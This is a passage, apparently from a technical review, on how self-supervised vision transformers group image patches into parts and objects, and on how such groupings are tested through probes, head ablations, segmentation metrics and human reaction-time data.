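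The probe trained on MAE was the most accurate on intact blobs, at 99.0%, although the same probe had barely beaten the baseline on photographs when trained on MAE. The two studies used different sizes of MAE, but the contrast suggests that a probe can use the embeddings to distinguish two simple shapes even when it can't easily use them to tell which differently coloured surfaces belong to one object.

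To find the attention heads responsible, Tartaglini and Lepori took a patch on a blob's outline and shifted its contents in small steps. At step $t=0$, the outline runs through the patch without a break. In a control condition they rotated the patch, which kept its pixels but broke the outline. For each head they compared the attention that neighbouring outline patches paid to the altered patch in the two conditions:

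$$S(t)=\max\left(1,\ \frac{\max_n a_n(t)}{\max_n a_n^{\mathrm{rot}}(t)}\right).$$

Here $a_n(t)$ is the attention from neighbour $n$, and $a_n^{\mathrm{rot}}(t)$ is the same quantity after the rotation. At $S=8$, a head's attention is eight times as high when the outline continues as when it is broken. Because the index cannot fall below 1, it cannot be used to identify heads that attend more to broken outlines.

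The high-scoring heads were mostly in the first four layers, and their scores peaked at $t=0$. In two untrained networks, every head beyond the first layer scored 1, so the sensitivity in later layers comes from training. The researchers also scored the heads on open curves and on the outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs. Scores on these datasets had an average pairwise correlation of 0.664, so heads that follow synthetic outlines tend to follow real ones.

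They then replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads with their average outputs and measured the accuracy of a same-object probe on a later layer. Some loss of accuracy would be unsurprising, so they calculated

$$\text{selectivity}=\Delta_{\text{intact}}-\Delta_{\text{scrambled}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the drop in accuracy on intact or scrambled shapes. A positive value means that the heads matter more when there is a continuous outline to follow. The researchers compared this with 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer. Removing the continuity heads was typically more selective in at least one layer of each model.

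They describe these results as "somewhat preliminary". The main comparison shows the most selective layer for each model, which favours a positive result. But many models have more than five heads that follow outlines, so some of the random sets probably included such heads, which would make the comparison too strict.

The experiment suggests that attention to continuous outlines helps build the same-object signal, but it doesn't test whether later layers use that signal. Continuity also explains only some groupings. It could help the model join the visible pieces of a mug's outline, but the handle and body share that outline, so the model needs another cue to separate them as parts.

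### Gestalt figures in masked autoencoders

MAE is convenient for testing whether a model uses groups because its output is a picture. It fills in hidden patches, so researchers can see directly whether a distant part of a shape affects its prediction.

Earlier work examined only internal activity. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed MAE a Kanizsa triangle, which is three discs, each with a wedge cut out, arranged so that people see a triangle that isn't drawn. This is a different team from the one that trained the same-object probes. In plots of the activity of selected attention heads, the area of the triangle stood out from the background when the discs were aligned, but not when they were misaligned. The model also responded similarly to the dots and the gaps along a dotted curve.

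Li, Wen and colleagues found that a single direction in MAE's activity separated objects from backgrounds fairly well in 1,495 photographs. When they applied this direction to ambiguous drawings, convex regions, those that bulge outwards, usually fell on the object side. People also tend to see convex regions as objects. Adding a border to one drawing reversed the assignment, so the response depends on more than the region's shape. A convolutional network trained by masked reconstruction also separated objects from backgrounds. The evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and the drawings are few and handmade.

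They also built a larger test, DiSRT, in which a model receives a photograph and two scrambled versions that match its local texture but have a different overall arrangement. The model passes a trial if its embedding of the original is the furthest from the other two. MAE and CLIP did better than supervised networks and DINOv2, although DINOv2 had done best in the comparison of same-object probes. Training a model further on classification lowered its DiSRT score.

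DiSRT probably measures more than sensitivity to overall arrangement. Some early layers of supervised networks scored almost 100%, while the final layers did much worse. Li, Wen and colleagues conclude that the networks capture the arrangement early and later discard it. But the scrambled images were made by an optimisation process that the researchers shortened from 100 steps to 10 to save time, and early layers could be detecting faint traces of that process.

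Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested MAE's output in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*. In one experiment, they hid a dot in a symmetrical pattern and shifted its visible counterpart by 6 or 12 pixels. The predicted dot shifted too, although everything visible near the gap stayed the same. The prediction became weaker when they disrupted the symmetry of the other dots. In another experiment, they rotated distant segments of a broken line, and the reconstruction of a missing segment changed even though its immediate neighbours hadn't moved. The paper presents these results as illustrated examples, without summary statistics, but they show that distant elements can influence the output.

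The most relevant experiment for parts and wholes used a cross with one arm hidden. MAE can fill the gap by continuing the edges beside it in a straight line, which leaves three arms, or by restoring the fourth arm to match the opposite one. Both completions fit all the visible pixels. The researchers measured how far MAE's prediction was from each completion in 72 variants of the figure.

To test whether the answer depends on the training images, they also trained two copies of MAE further, one on 100,000 natural photographs and the other on *texforms* made from the same photographs. Texforms keep some of the texture and coarse form of a photograph but make its objects unrecognisable.

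| Model | Error relative to a straight edge | Error relative to a fourth arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original MAE | 0.2245 | 0.0496 |
| Further training on photographs | 0.2690 | 0.0731 |
| Further training on texforms | 0.0074 | 0.2468 |

The original MAE and the copy trained on photographs came closer to restoring the arm, while the copy trained on texforms drew the straight edge almost perfectly. Training on texforms therefore changed which completion the model favoured, and a loss of drawing ability can't explain the result. The effect was weaker for a similar figure, a circle with lobes. The original model only slightly favoured restoring the missing lobe, and the texform model favoured a smooth edge.

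This is fairly strong evidence that the arrangement of objects in training images helps sustain these completions. However, there was only one training run of each kind, and both started from a model already trained on natural images, so the experiment can't show how the preference first arose. The model might also restore the arm by copying pixels from the opposite side, without representing the cross as a whole with four parts.

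MAE consists of an encoder, which processes the visible patches, and a decoder, which fills in the rest. Li, Lin and colleagues exchanged these components between the two further-trained models. On a scale from −1 for a straight edge to +1 for a restored arm, the results for the cross were:

| | Decoder trained on photographs | Decoder trained on texforms |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on photographs | +0.83 | −0.59 |
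| Encoder trained on texforms | −0.97 | −0.95 |

Only the matched encoder and decoder trained on photographs favoured the arm on average. Both components may contribute to the completion, or an encoder and decoder from different training runs may work poorly together. If both contribute, read-outs could miss some of the computation that relates one part of an image to another, because researchers usually study MAE's encoder and discard its decoder.

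The same study tested the decoder's 128 attention heads. For 24 pictures of lines, the researchers copied each head's activity from a run with an aligned line into a run with a disrupted one, and vice versa. They ranked the heads by how much this helped or harmed the reconstruction. On 40 other pictures, switching off the top 32 heads raised the error from 0.0560 to 0.0807, close to the 0.0817 for disrupted lines with every head intact. The researchers did not switch off random heads for comparison, and losing a quarter of the heads might damage any reconstruction, as they note.

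The tasks also showed little sign of sharing one grouping mechanism. Of the 16 heads that mattered most for completing lines, none were among the 16 that mattered most for the accuracy of boundaries in Kanizsa figures. Two were among the top 16 for choosing between local and global completions, the number expected by chance. But the tasks use different pictures and scores, so the lack of overlap doesn't prove that each principle has its own heads.

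### Changing the border between figure and ground

*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) examines whether a model treats hidden patches as part of an object or part of its background. The model is BEiT, a masked model that predicts an entry from a fixed list of visual codes for each hidden patch. The 10,000 test pictures showed darts, which are four-sided shapes with a notch cut into one side. When the notch was hidden, BEiT reliably favoured filling it in to make a triangle over leaving it empty, as in the real dart.

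Each attention head adds a vector $o_h$ to a patch's embedding, so Arnold and Gröbner could estimate its direct contribution to this choice:

$$A_h=o_h^{\top}(w_{\text{figure}}-w_{\text{ground}}).$$

The vectors $w_{\text{figure}}$ and $w_{\text{ground}}$ are the output weights for codes that would fill the notch and codes that would leave it empty. A positive result favours the triangle. The preference summed over all components stayed near zero through most of the network and became clear only in the last layer, where it varied widely between pictures. However, one head in the first layer consistently but weakly favoured the triangle, and a head in the tenth layer had the opposite effect.

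Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the first-layer head's output by 0.3. BEiT's predictions moved from the triangle towards the dart, and the notch reappeared in the example shown. The head's direct contribution was too small to determine the outcome, so most of the effect must have passed through later layers. They describe the head as a seed for the preference.

This is better evidence of use than a probe's score, because changing the model internally altered its output without any retraining. But the researchers tested several heads at strengths from −2 to 2 and gave detailed results for only one. Without the same figures for other first-layer heads, we can't tell whether this head specifically favours convex shapes or whether many disturbances in the early layers would have a similar effect. The experiment also covers only one model and artificial black-and-white shapes.

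### Groups defined by their effect on the output

Interventions also offer a different definition of a group. Two regions belong together if their joint effect on the model's output differs from the sum of their separate effects. Let $F(A)$ be an output, such as the score for the class "mug", when only region $A$ is visible. The interaction between regions $A$ and $B$ is

$$I(A,B)=F(A\cup B)-F(A)-F(B)+F(\varnothing).$$

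The last term is the output when no region is visible. It appears because $F(A)$ and $F(B)$ each include this starting value. An interaction of zero means that the effects add up. The interaction is positive if the regions are more informative together, and negative if they provide much of the same information.

Similar patches often provide the same information, so a hierarchy based on interactions can differ sharply from one based on similarity. Consider four patches from the earlier mug example, one on the handle (H2), two on the body (B1, B2) and one on the table (T1). Suppose that the "mug" score is 0 with nothing visible, 1.0 for H2 alone and 1.5 for either body patch alone. The table patch never affects the score. The other invented scores give these interactions:

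| Visible patches | Dissimilarity | "Mug" score together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2 and B1 | 0.30 | 4.0 | +1.5 |
| H2 and B2 | 0.40 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| B1 and B2 | 0.15 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| B2 and T1 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 0 |

Average linkage on the dissimilarities first joins B1 to B2 to form the body, then adds the handle to form the mug, and finally adds the table to form the scene. Merging by the largest positive interaction instead joins H2 to B1 first, so its tree never contains the body as a group. It does this because a handle attached to something is much better evidence for a mug than either piece alone.

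The next merge depends on how the merging rule treats negative interactions. Suppose all three mug patches together score 4.5. The interaction between the H2–B1 group and B2 is then $4.5-4.0-1.5=-1.0$. A rule that picks the highest value would choose an interaction of zero with the table instead, so it would merge the table patch with something before completing the mug, and the tree would have no group for the mug alone. With the same scores, a rule that picks the largest absolute value would complete the mug first, and the tree would contain the mug as a group.

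In 2018, Singh, Murdoch and Yu introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition, a method for building trees from a network's predictions. It estimates a group's contribution by splitting each layer's activity into the part that comes from the group and the part that comes from everything else. It then enlarges groups by adding neighbouring pixels, starting with the additions that change the estimated contribution most. The resulting tree explains one prediction, so a different class score for the same image could give a different tree. A tree of patch similarities doesn't use class scores.

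Effect-based groups also depend on how one hides the rest of the image. Covering it with grey introduces new edges, and blurring it leaves rough shapes visible. With a vision transformer, one can instead leave the other patches out of the input sequence. *Keeping Parts Honest* does this to encode a part in isolation, so that attention can't bring in information from the rest of the image.

Many classifiers that claim to explain their decisions by parts depend heavily on such outside information. Let $e_n$ be the evidence that a classifier attributes to part $n$ of the full image. Let $e_n^{\text{alone}}$ be its evidence for that part once every other part has been removed, and $e_n^{\text{gone}}$ its evidence once only part $n$ has been removed. The study measured

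$$\text{cross}=\frac{\sum_n |e_n-e_n^{\text{alone}}|}{\sum_n |e_n|},\qquad \text{retained}=\frac{\sum_n |e_n^{\text{gone}}|}{\sum_n |e_n|}.$$

If the evidence for a bird's wing came only from the wing, removing the other parts would not change it ("cross" would be zero), and removing the wing would leave little of it ("retained" would be small). In five existing part-based classifiers tested on bird photographs, cross ranged from 8% to 52% and retained from 62% to 108%. The method of removal sometimes made a large difference. One classifier, PDiscoFormer, retained 66% of its evidence when the part was covered with a plain colour and 108% when it was blurred.

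Encoding each part in isolation reduced PDiscoFormer's accuracy from 88.8% to 55.9%. Some of that drop was due to the unfamiliar input, since retraining the last layers on isolated parts raised accuracy to 85.1%. Other classifiers recovered much less. ProtoViT's accuracy, for example, fell from 82.5% to 0.7% and rose to 15.4% after retraining.

This mixing also complicates similarity-based trees. The embeddings of a handle and a body may be similar because each contains information about the other. To test this, one could encode the two regions separately and compare them again. If most of their similarity disappeared, their grouping would depend on encoding them together rather than on resemblance between them. Shared position signals would still need a separate control.

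The classifier proposed in *Keeping Parts Honest* avoids the mixing by building a graph of isolated parts. It passes each part through the network alone, and lets two parts exchange information only in the last layers, in a separate calculation for that pair. The score for class $c$ is then an exact sum:

$$z_c=\sum_k z_c^{(k)}+\sum_{u<v} z_c^{(uv)}.$$

The first sum has a term for each part, and the second has a term for each pair of parts, which makes 15 pairs for six parts. On bird photographs, each part's reported contribution had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual effect of removing it, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. The design makes a high correlation likely, because removing a part leaves the terms for the other parts nearly unchanged. The result is just as useful, because a user can still predict what removing a part will do.

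The pair terms resemble interactions. If removing a part deleted only its own term and its pair terms, the formula for $I$ would give exactly $z_c^{(uv)}$, though in practice the classifier also adjusts its weights for the size of each part and the number of pairs. But a pair term may repeat evidence that either part could have supplied alone, because it is calculated from all the patches in both parts and trained to recognise the class on its own.

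The sign of a raw interaction from this classifier is also uninformative. Each term is a positive weight times (cosine similarity minus one), which is never above zero, so almost every pair would look redundant. Comparing the terms for the predicted class with those for the closest competing classes, as in the classifier's explanations, avoids this problem.

Adding the pair terms raised accuracy from 89.2% to 90.0% overall, and by 2.9 points on the quarter of images with the most ambiguous parts. This suggests that pairs sometimes supply useful evidence, though the overall gain is small. The method fixes the nesting in advance and doesn't use the pair terms to merge parts, so the graph isn't a hierarchy derived from effects. The method also trains the last layers on bird labels, so its interactions describe a new classifier more than the frozen DINOv2 model it started from.

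For a self-supervised model without class scores, the natural output to use is its prediction on its own training task. One could hide the rim of a mug from MAE and measure how much its prediction of the rim improves when the handle is visible, when the body is visible, and when both are. The interaction would then concern how the model predicts one region from others, which is close to Greff and colleagues' idea that an object's parts should predict each other. MAE's encoder already works with incomplete sets of patches, so leaving regions out would disturb it less than it would most models. The resulting tree could still depend on which patch one hid, so a group would be more convincing if it appeared for many hidden patches.

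## Comparing a model's groups with human annotations and human judgments

The most common way to check a model's groups is to compare them with outlines that people have drawn. But an outline also depends on where the annotator chose to stop dividing the image. If the annotator outlined a whole mug and the model returned a handle and a body, standard scores count this as an error, even though the model may be right at a finer level.

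### How people choose a level

For *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images* (2001), Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues asked people to divide photographs into pieces that each showed a distinct thing and were all about equally important. They suggested between 2 and 20 pieces but deliberately left the level of grouping open. The first version of the collection held 150 segmentations of 50 photographs by ten people. Two people's segmentations of the same photograph could differ tenfold in their number of segments. Often one was a refinement of the other, dividing the same regions further. Martin and colleagues therefore think of a person's perception of a scene as a tree, and two people can share the same tree but stop at different depths.

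Other projects set the level of grouping before annotation begins. COCO's annotators outline every instance of a given category, so if the list of categories includes mugs but not handles, they outline each mug as a whole.

People can also disagree about which object to outline. *Predicting Foreground Object Ambiguity and Efficiently Crowdsourcing the Segmentation(s)* (Gurari, He and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a pile of crayons, where one annotator might outline a single crayon and another the whole set. The researchers showed nearly 14,000 images to online workers, with five workers for each image, and asked whether everyone would pick the same object. Most of the five said no for 51% of the images in Martin and colleagues' collection, but for only 5% in a collection of horse pictures.

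These judgments probably overstate the disagreement somewhat. On 100 images that already had three outlines each, they were right 79% of the time about whether the outlines agreed, and most of the errors were false predictions of disagreement. They also combine ambiguity about the level within one tree, such as one crayon or the whole set, with ambiguity about which object is meant at the same level, such as one crayon or its neighbour.

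### An error measure that allows refinement

To compare segmentations at different levels, Martin and colleagues defined an error that ignores refinement. Let $R(S,p)$ be the segment that contains pixel $p$ in segmentation $S$. The local error is the share of the first segmentation's segment that lies outside the second's:

$$E(S_1,S_2,p)=\frac{|R(S_1,p)\setminus R(S_2,p)|}{|R(S_1,p)|}.$$

It is zero when the first segment lies wholly inside the second. There are two ways to combine the errors over all $n$ pixels, the global and the local consistency error:

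$$\mathrm{GCE}=\frac1n\min\Bigl\{\sum_p E(S_1,S_2,p),\ \sum_p E(S_2,S_1,p)\Bigr\},$$

$$\mathrm{LCE}=\frac1n\sum_p\min\bigl\{E(S_1,S_2,p),\ E(S_2,S_1,p)\bigr\}.$$

In the earlier mug picture, suppose one person marks the mug (40 patches) and the table (156), and another marks the handle (6), the body (34) and the table. Each of the second person's segments lies inside one of the first person's, so the GCE and LCE between them are both zero. Now suppose a third person also marks only a mug and a table, but includes ten patches of the table's shadow in the mug. The GCE between the first and third person is about 0.08 and the LCE about 0.04, because the third person's mug overlaps the first person's table and neither segment contains the other.

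The two measures differ when each person divides a different part of the image more finely. If one person splits the mug and another splits the table, the GCE counts this as an error and the LCE doesn't. The LCE suits a tree better because it is zero exactly when one tree can hold every segment from both people. The two segments containing any given pixel are then nested, so no two segments partly overlap.

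The mean GCE was 0.11 and the mean LCE 0.07 for pairs of human segmentations of the same photograph. For segmentations of different photographs, the means were 0.39 and 0.30. (The printed caption reverses the last two values, but by definition LCE cannot exceed GCE.) People therefore agree far more than they would by chance, if we ignore differences in how finely they divide the image.

Because of this tolerance, segmentations with one segment per pixel or one segment for the whole image have zero error against any annotation, though they are useless. A segment of one pixel lies inside whatever segment contains it, and every segment lies inside the whole image. The bottom and top of any dendrogram would score perfectly for the same reason. In the real data, people divided one photograph so little that every segmentation of every other photograph counted as a refinement of theirs, which produced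 a spike at zero error in the comparisons between different photographs.

Martin and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing segmentations with similar numbers of segments. If people had divided a photograph into 4, 9 and 13 segments, the researchers also used normalized cut to divide it into 4, 9 and 13. This version of normalized cut used contours and textures rather than learned embeddings. Its mean GCE against the human segmentations was 0.28, much worse than the mean of 0.11 between human segmentations.

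Matching the number of groups doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a partition of the mug picture puts two table patches in a group each and everything else in a third. It has as many groups as the annotation of handle, body and table, and its GCE against that annotation is 0.02, lower than the error for including a little shadow in the mug. An algorithm that splits off single patches, as the unnormalised cut did, would therefore still score well.

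### Matching several groups to one object

Most recent work instead matches groups to annotated objects and scores each match by IoU. Suppose an annotated object covers 100 patches, and the model divides exactly those patches into groups of 50, 30 and 20. The groups have IoUs of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 with the object, while their union has an IoU of 1.0.

A widely used score, panoptic quality, is

$$\mathrm{PQ}=\frac{\sum\mathrm{IoU}}{TP+\tfrac12 FP+\tfrac12 FN},$$

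where the sum covers the matched objects, $TP$ is their number, $FP$ is the number of unmatched groups and $FN$ the number of unmatched objects. It normally counts a match only if the IoU is *above* 0.5. Because groups don't overlap, at most one group can pass that threshold for a given object, so nobody has to decide which group to match. In the example no group passes, and the score is zero.

Großkopf, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Instance Matching*, studied what happens below 0.5, where a rule has to choose among several candidates. In many-to-one matching, each group can belong to only one object, but one object can have several groups, and the score uses the IoU of their union. Each group must still exceed a threshold by itself. Applied to the example, their definitions give:

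| Matching rule | Groups credited | IoU | PQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, IoU above 0.5 | none | none | 0 |
| One-to-one, IoU above 0.1 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Many-to-one, IoU above 0.1 | 50, 30 and 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Many-to-one, IoU above 0.2 | 50 and 30 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The same three groups can score anything from 0 to 1. The last row also shows a problem for parts, which are often small. If a mug covers 40 patches and its handle covers 6 of them, the handle's IoU with the mug is 0.15, so a threshold of 0.2 would exclude the handle no matter how accurate its outline was.

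Großkopf and colleagues suggest averaging PQ over all thresholds to avoid choosing one. In the example, this gives about 0.30 for many-to-one matching and 0.125 for one-to-one. A model that returned the object as a single group would score 1.0, so even the more lenient many-to-one matching heavily penalises a model for dividing the object further.

Their framework also scores annotated parts, but only within a matched object. If the model has no match for a mug, even a perfect outline of its handle scores zero. This makes sense for testing a part-whole hierarchy, since the handle is only half of the relation. But under a strict one-to-one rule, a model that misses the object level gets no credit for any parts it got right. With many-to-one matching, the separate pieces can together count as the mug and still get credit as parts.

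Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open-World Video Segmentation over Long Horizons*, proposed a more permissive rule, which they call granularity-aware matching. Instead of IoU, it uses the share of the group that lies on the object:

$$S(p,g)=\frac{|p\cap g|}{|p|},$$

for a predicted group $p$ and an annotated object $g$. Each group goes to the object with the largest share, provided that share is at least 0.5. All three groups in the example lie wholly on the object, so $S=1$ for each and together they earn full credit. A small handle would no longer fall below the threshold.

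The matching rule can greatly change a comparison between systems. Su and colleagues compared their video system Savvy, which combines SAM masks of several sizes, with EntitySAM, which learned from COCO's object annotations. On one set of videos, Savvy scored 26.2 out of 100 and EntitySAM 54.7 with strict matching. With granularity-aware matching, they scored 55.4 and 59.2, so most of the gap came from Savvy dividing the scenes differently from the annotators. The rule matters much less for models trained on annotations similar to those used to score them. For Mask2Former on COCO objects, Großkopf and colleagues found PQ values of 64.8 with one-to-one matching and 66.1 with many-to-one matching.

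But granularity-aware matching also fails to penalize meaningless divisions. Su and colleagues cut every Savvy mask into two, four or eight stripes of roughly equal area. This raised the score for individual frames from 58.5 to 60.7, 62.3 and 62.6, respectively, when it should have fallen or stayed the same.

Cutting a group into smaller pieces can raise the score by hiding a mistake. Suppose a group covers 60 patches of a mug and 40 of the table. The rule assigns the whole group to the mug and penalises the 40 table patches. If the group is cut into stripes near the border, the rule assigns the stripes on the table to the table, and the original error no longer lowers the score.

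Su and colleagues report extra measures that expose such fragmentation. One is the share of an object that its largest group covers, scaled by how many objects the system finds. It fell from 58.0 to 10.7 with eight stripes. Their score for tracking over a whole video also fell, from 31.3 to 22.2. These measures show that an object is in pieces, but they can't distinguish good pieces from bad ones. In the 100-patch example, three sets of 50, 30 and 20 patches scattered at random over the object would get the same matching score and fragmentation measures as three real parts.

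A union score is therefore best read as a test of whether the model's groups stay on one side of the object's outline. 100 single-patch groups would pass this test perfectly. Testing how the model divides the inside of the object requires part annotations or other evidence about the parts.

### Picking the best node of a tree

Scoring a whole dendrogram leads to the opposite error. A common method finds the node with the highest IoU for each annotated region and averages the results. The annotation then determines which level is used, and choosing the best of thousands of nodes inflates the score. A binary tree over $n$ patches has $n$ single patches and $n-1$ merges, so a tree over the 1,369 patches of a 37 by 37 grid has 2,737 nodes. Segmentation covering, an older measure that Su and colleagues describe, also takes the best-overlapping region each time. Choosing the best of ten granularity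 settings, as in the UnSAMv2 evaluation, is a milder version of the same problem.

A tree can score well this way without using the image at all. For example, a tree could divide a 32 by 32 grid of patches in half, divide each half into two squares, and continue down to single patches. One level of this tree has four blocks of 16 by 16 patches. An object that fills a 12 by 12 square inside one of these blocks has an IoU of $144/256\approx0.56$ with the block, which counts as a match under the strict rule. If the same object is in the middle of the grid, all the early cuts cross it, and the best node has an IoU of only about 0.21. The inflation therefore depends on where the object is.

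Small parts benefit even more, because every tree contains each patch as its own group. A part that exactly fills two patches therefore gets an IoU of at least 0.5 from any tree, and a part that exactly fills one patch gets 1.0. High scores for small parts could come entirely from these single-patch groups at the bottom of the tree.

The natural baseline is to score trees from the wrong photographs. One would take the model's tree for one image, apply the same best-node rule to the annotations of another, and average over many such pairs. The borrowed trees have the same number of nodes and similar sizes and shapes of group, as well as any tendency of the model to separate the centre from the edges. They lack only the connection to the objects in the image. Martin and colleagues' comparison of segmentations from different photographs served much the same purpose. With $s$ for the average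 score of the correct trees and $b$ for that of the borrowed ones, a corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

After adjusting for the baseline, a score of 0.70 with a baseline of 0.45 becomes about 0.45. The baseline depends on size, so it should be calculated separately for small parts and large objects.

Even the corrected score allows a different height for each annotation. It can show that the tree contains a mug-shaped group somewhere, but not that mugs, plates and spoons appear at the same level. A stricter test would choose one cutting height using some photographs and score the resulting partitions on others. But if the model's levels don't lie at the same height in every photograph, this test will miss groups that the tree contains.

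### Reaction times in a two-dot task

Masks record only whether two patches belong to the same object. Adeli and colleagues collected a graded measure, the time people take to decide this. They showed 72 undergraduates a photograph with one dot in the centre and another to the side, and the students pressed a button to indicate whether both dots were on the same object. The dots appeared a second before the photograph, and participants had to keep their eyes on the central one.

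The photographs came from COCO. In each, an annotated object covered the centre and a second object overlapped it. The researchers placed the outer dot in four ways, on the same or a different object and about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle from the centre, so that participants couldn't work out the answer from distance alone. The 255 photographs made 1,020 trials. Each participant saw a photograph in only one of its four versions, so about 18 people contributed to each trial.

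People answered correctly 90% of the time. They were faster when both dots lay on one object, especially when the dots were close together. Distance made little difference when the dots lay on different objects. Decisions also took longer when the dots lay on parts with different textures, when a line inside the object separated them, or when the photograph contained several objects of one category. Reaction times can show that a cat's head and body are harder to group than two points on its back, a difference missing from an annotator's mask, which treats all points on the cat alike.

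The researchers then tried to predict each trial's mean reaction time from nine vision models. For each trial, they joined the final-layer embeddings at the two dots and trained a network with two layers of weights to predict the time. They trained it on 90% of the trials and tested it on the remaining 10%, repeating this with a different 10% until they had tested every trial.

To account for noise, the researchers randomly split the participants into halves 20 times. The two halves' mean reaction times had an average rank correlation of 0.42, which they used as a *noise ceiling*. They divided each model's correlation with the half-group means by this ceiling. The table also gives the accuracy, on the same trials, of the same-or-different read-out they trained on COCO's outlines.

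| Model | Same/different accuracy | Correlation with reaction times | Divided by 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 91.9% | 0.348 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0% | 0.324 | 0.77 |
| DINOv3, convolutional copy | 86.7% | 0.321 | 0.76 |
| MAE | 80.7% | 0.313 | 0.74 |
| DINO | 76.5% | 0.298 | 0.71 |
| Supervised transformer, larger dataset | 72.2% | 0.247 | 0.59 |
| Supervised transformer | 70.6% | 0.249 | 0.59 |
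| Supervised convolutional, larger dataset | 67.4% | 0.235 | 0.56 |
| Supervised convolutional | 60.0% | 0.197 | 0.47 |

The transformers are all the same "Base" size, so the differences among them come from training. MAE does much better here than it did with the same-object probes of Li and colleagues.

The value of 0.83 means that the DINOv3 read-out predicted the reaction times of half the participants 83% as well as the other half did. A perfect model would predict them better than the other half did, because both halves are noisy and so correlate less with each other than either does with the true average. If their errors are independent, a model that knew the true average for every trial would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.42}\approx0.65$ with each half. DINOv3 reaches about 0.54 of that limit. The order of the models stays the same, but they leave more unexplained than the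 values in the table imply.

Adeli and colleagues also measured how well each model's raw patch similarities distinguish objects, without a trained read-out. They computed the cosine similarity between the central dot's patch and every other patch, then calculated the AUC for using these similarities to separate patches on the central object from patches elsewhere. Across the nine models, this AUC had a rank correlation of 0.950 with the fit to reaction times. With a linear read-out in place of the small network, the correlation was still 0.917, so the result doesn't depend on a powerful read-out.

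A correlation of 0.950 is high, but nine models provide limited evidence, especially when they fall into families. The nine include three DINO transformers, one convolutional network trained to imitate DINOv3, and four supervised models. Any property that separates the DINO family from the supervised models would correlate with the human data.

A stronger reason for caution is that same/different accuracy puts the models in the table in almost the same order as the fit to reaction times. Only the two supervised transformers swap places, so the rank correlation is about 0.98. For ranking these models, the reaction times therefore add almost nothing to the answers derived from COCO's masks. One likely reason is that people answer faster on same-object trials, so a read-out that separates "same" from "different" already predicts some of the variation in reaction time.

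When Adeli and colleagues analysed the four kinds of trial separately, DINOv3's predictions still correlated with the reaction times, at between 0.32 and 0.43. The correct answer is the same for every trial of a given kind, so it can't explain these correlations, and the embeddings must carry information about which cases people find hard. This is the best evidence in the study that the model's grouping resembles human grouping in a graded way.

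It is less clear what that information is. A small object, a busy background or a dot close to an outline would slow people down, and a read-out could detect any of these without representing the grouping itself. The description of the cross-validation also mentions held-out trials, not held-out photographs. The four trials of a photograph share the same central patch, so unless the researchers kept all four in the same fold, the read-out could have learned that some photographs are difficult and applied this to their held-out trials.

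The human data are also biased towards the annotators' choices. COCO's masks determined which photographs qualified and which answers were correct. The researchers removed photographs where the intended object was ambiguous, the cases where people might choose different levels. Participants heard a tone when their answer disagreed with the masks, so they could learn the annotators' definition of an object during the experiment. The main analysis excluded wrong answers, although including them gave largely the same pattern.

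Moreover, participants judged only whole objects. Their slower responses across parts suggest that reaction times contain some information about parts, but the study didn't test whether the models predict that slowing. One could test this with the existing data by labelling the parts and comparing pairs of dots on the same part with pairs the same distance apart on different parts. A new experiment could ask whether two dots are on the same *part*, without feedback, and include the ambiguous photographs. The share of people who answer "same" would be a second graded measure, alongside reaction time.

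### Copying one model's similarities into another

A correlation across models can't show that object-centred similarity causes the better fit. Adeli and colleagues therefore changed the similarities directly. They took the four supervised models and retrained the last block of each on ImageNet classification, with an added penalty for differences between its Gram matrix and DINOv3's:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+10\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(S_{ij}^{\text{model}}-S_{ij}^{\text{DINOv3}}\bigr)^2 .$$

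Here $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of patches $i$ and $j$, and $N$ is the number of patches. The penalty is close to Gram anchoring, except that the target comes from a different model.

Accuracy on the same/different task rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points. The fit to reaction times, divided by 0.42, rose from 0.59 to 0.72 in one supervised transformer and from 0.59 to 0.70 in the other. The convolutional models gained less. Retraining without the penalty gave the same ImageNet accuracy, so better classification can't account for the gains.

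As a control, the researchers instead trained the two transformers to match DINOv3's class token, which summarizes the whole image. The fit to reaction times didn't improve (0.59 to 0.59, and 0.59 to 0.58), so imitating that summary is not enough, and the relations among patches matter.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of nine models, because each model serves as its own baseline. But the control doesn't rule out that almost any sensible target for the patches would have helped, since the class token is a single vector while the Gram matrix constrains every pair of patches. Nearness between patches could explain some of the gain, as it could for the same-object probes. Training the same models on a Gram matrix computed from patch positions alone would show how much. Training them on DINOv3's similarities with the differences within each object averaged out would show whether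 the fine structure matters, including any distinction between parts.

### Likeness to people as evidence about a model

It is reasonable to treat agreement with humans as support for a reading of a model's groups. "Handle", "mug" and "scene" are human descriptions, so a claim that a model has a handle group means little unless the group covers what people call a handle. If the purpose is to explain a model to people or to let them select parts with a click, agreement is close to the goal.

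Detailed agreement is also unlikely to arise by chance. DINOv3 was trained without region labels or reaction times, yet its embeddings predict which correct decisions take people longer. Shared difficulties are stronger evidence of similar grouping than shared successes, because there are many ways to find the outline of a mug but fewer reasons to struggle with the same pairs of points.

Scoring read-outs by their agreement with human groupings can favor one that misdescribes the model. Suppose a model treats a mug and its shadow as one unit. An accurate read-out would group them together and score badly. A read-out that snapped its groups to the edges in the photograph, or had learned from human masks, would separate them and score well, even though the model groups them together. If researchers select read-outs by their agreement with human groupings, they will tend to discard the ones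 that reveal where the model differs from people.

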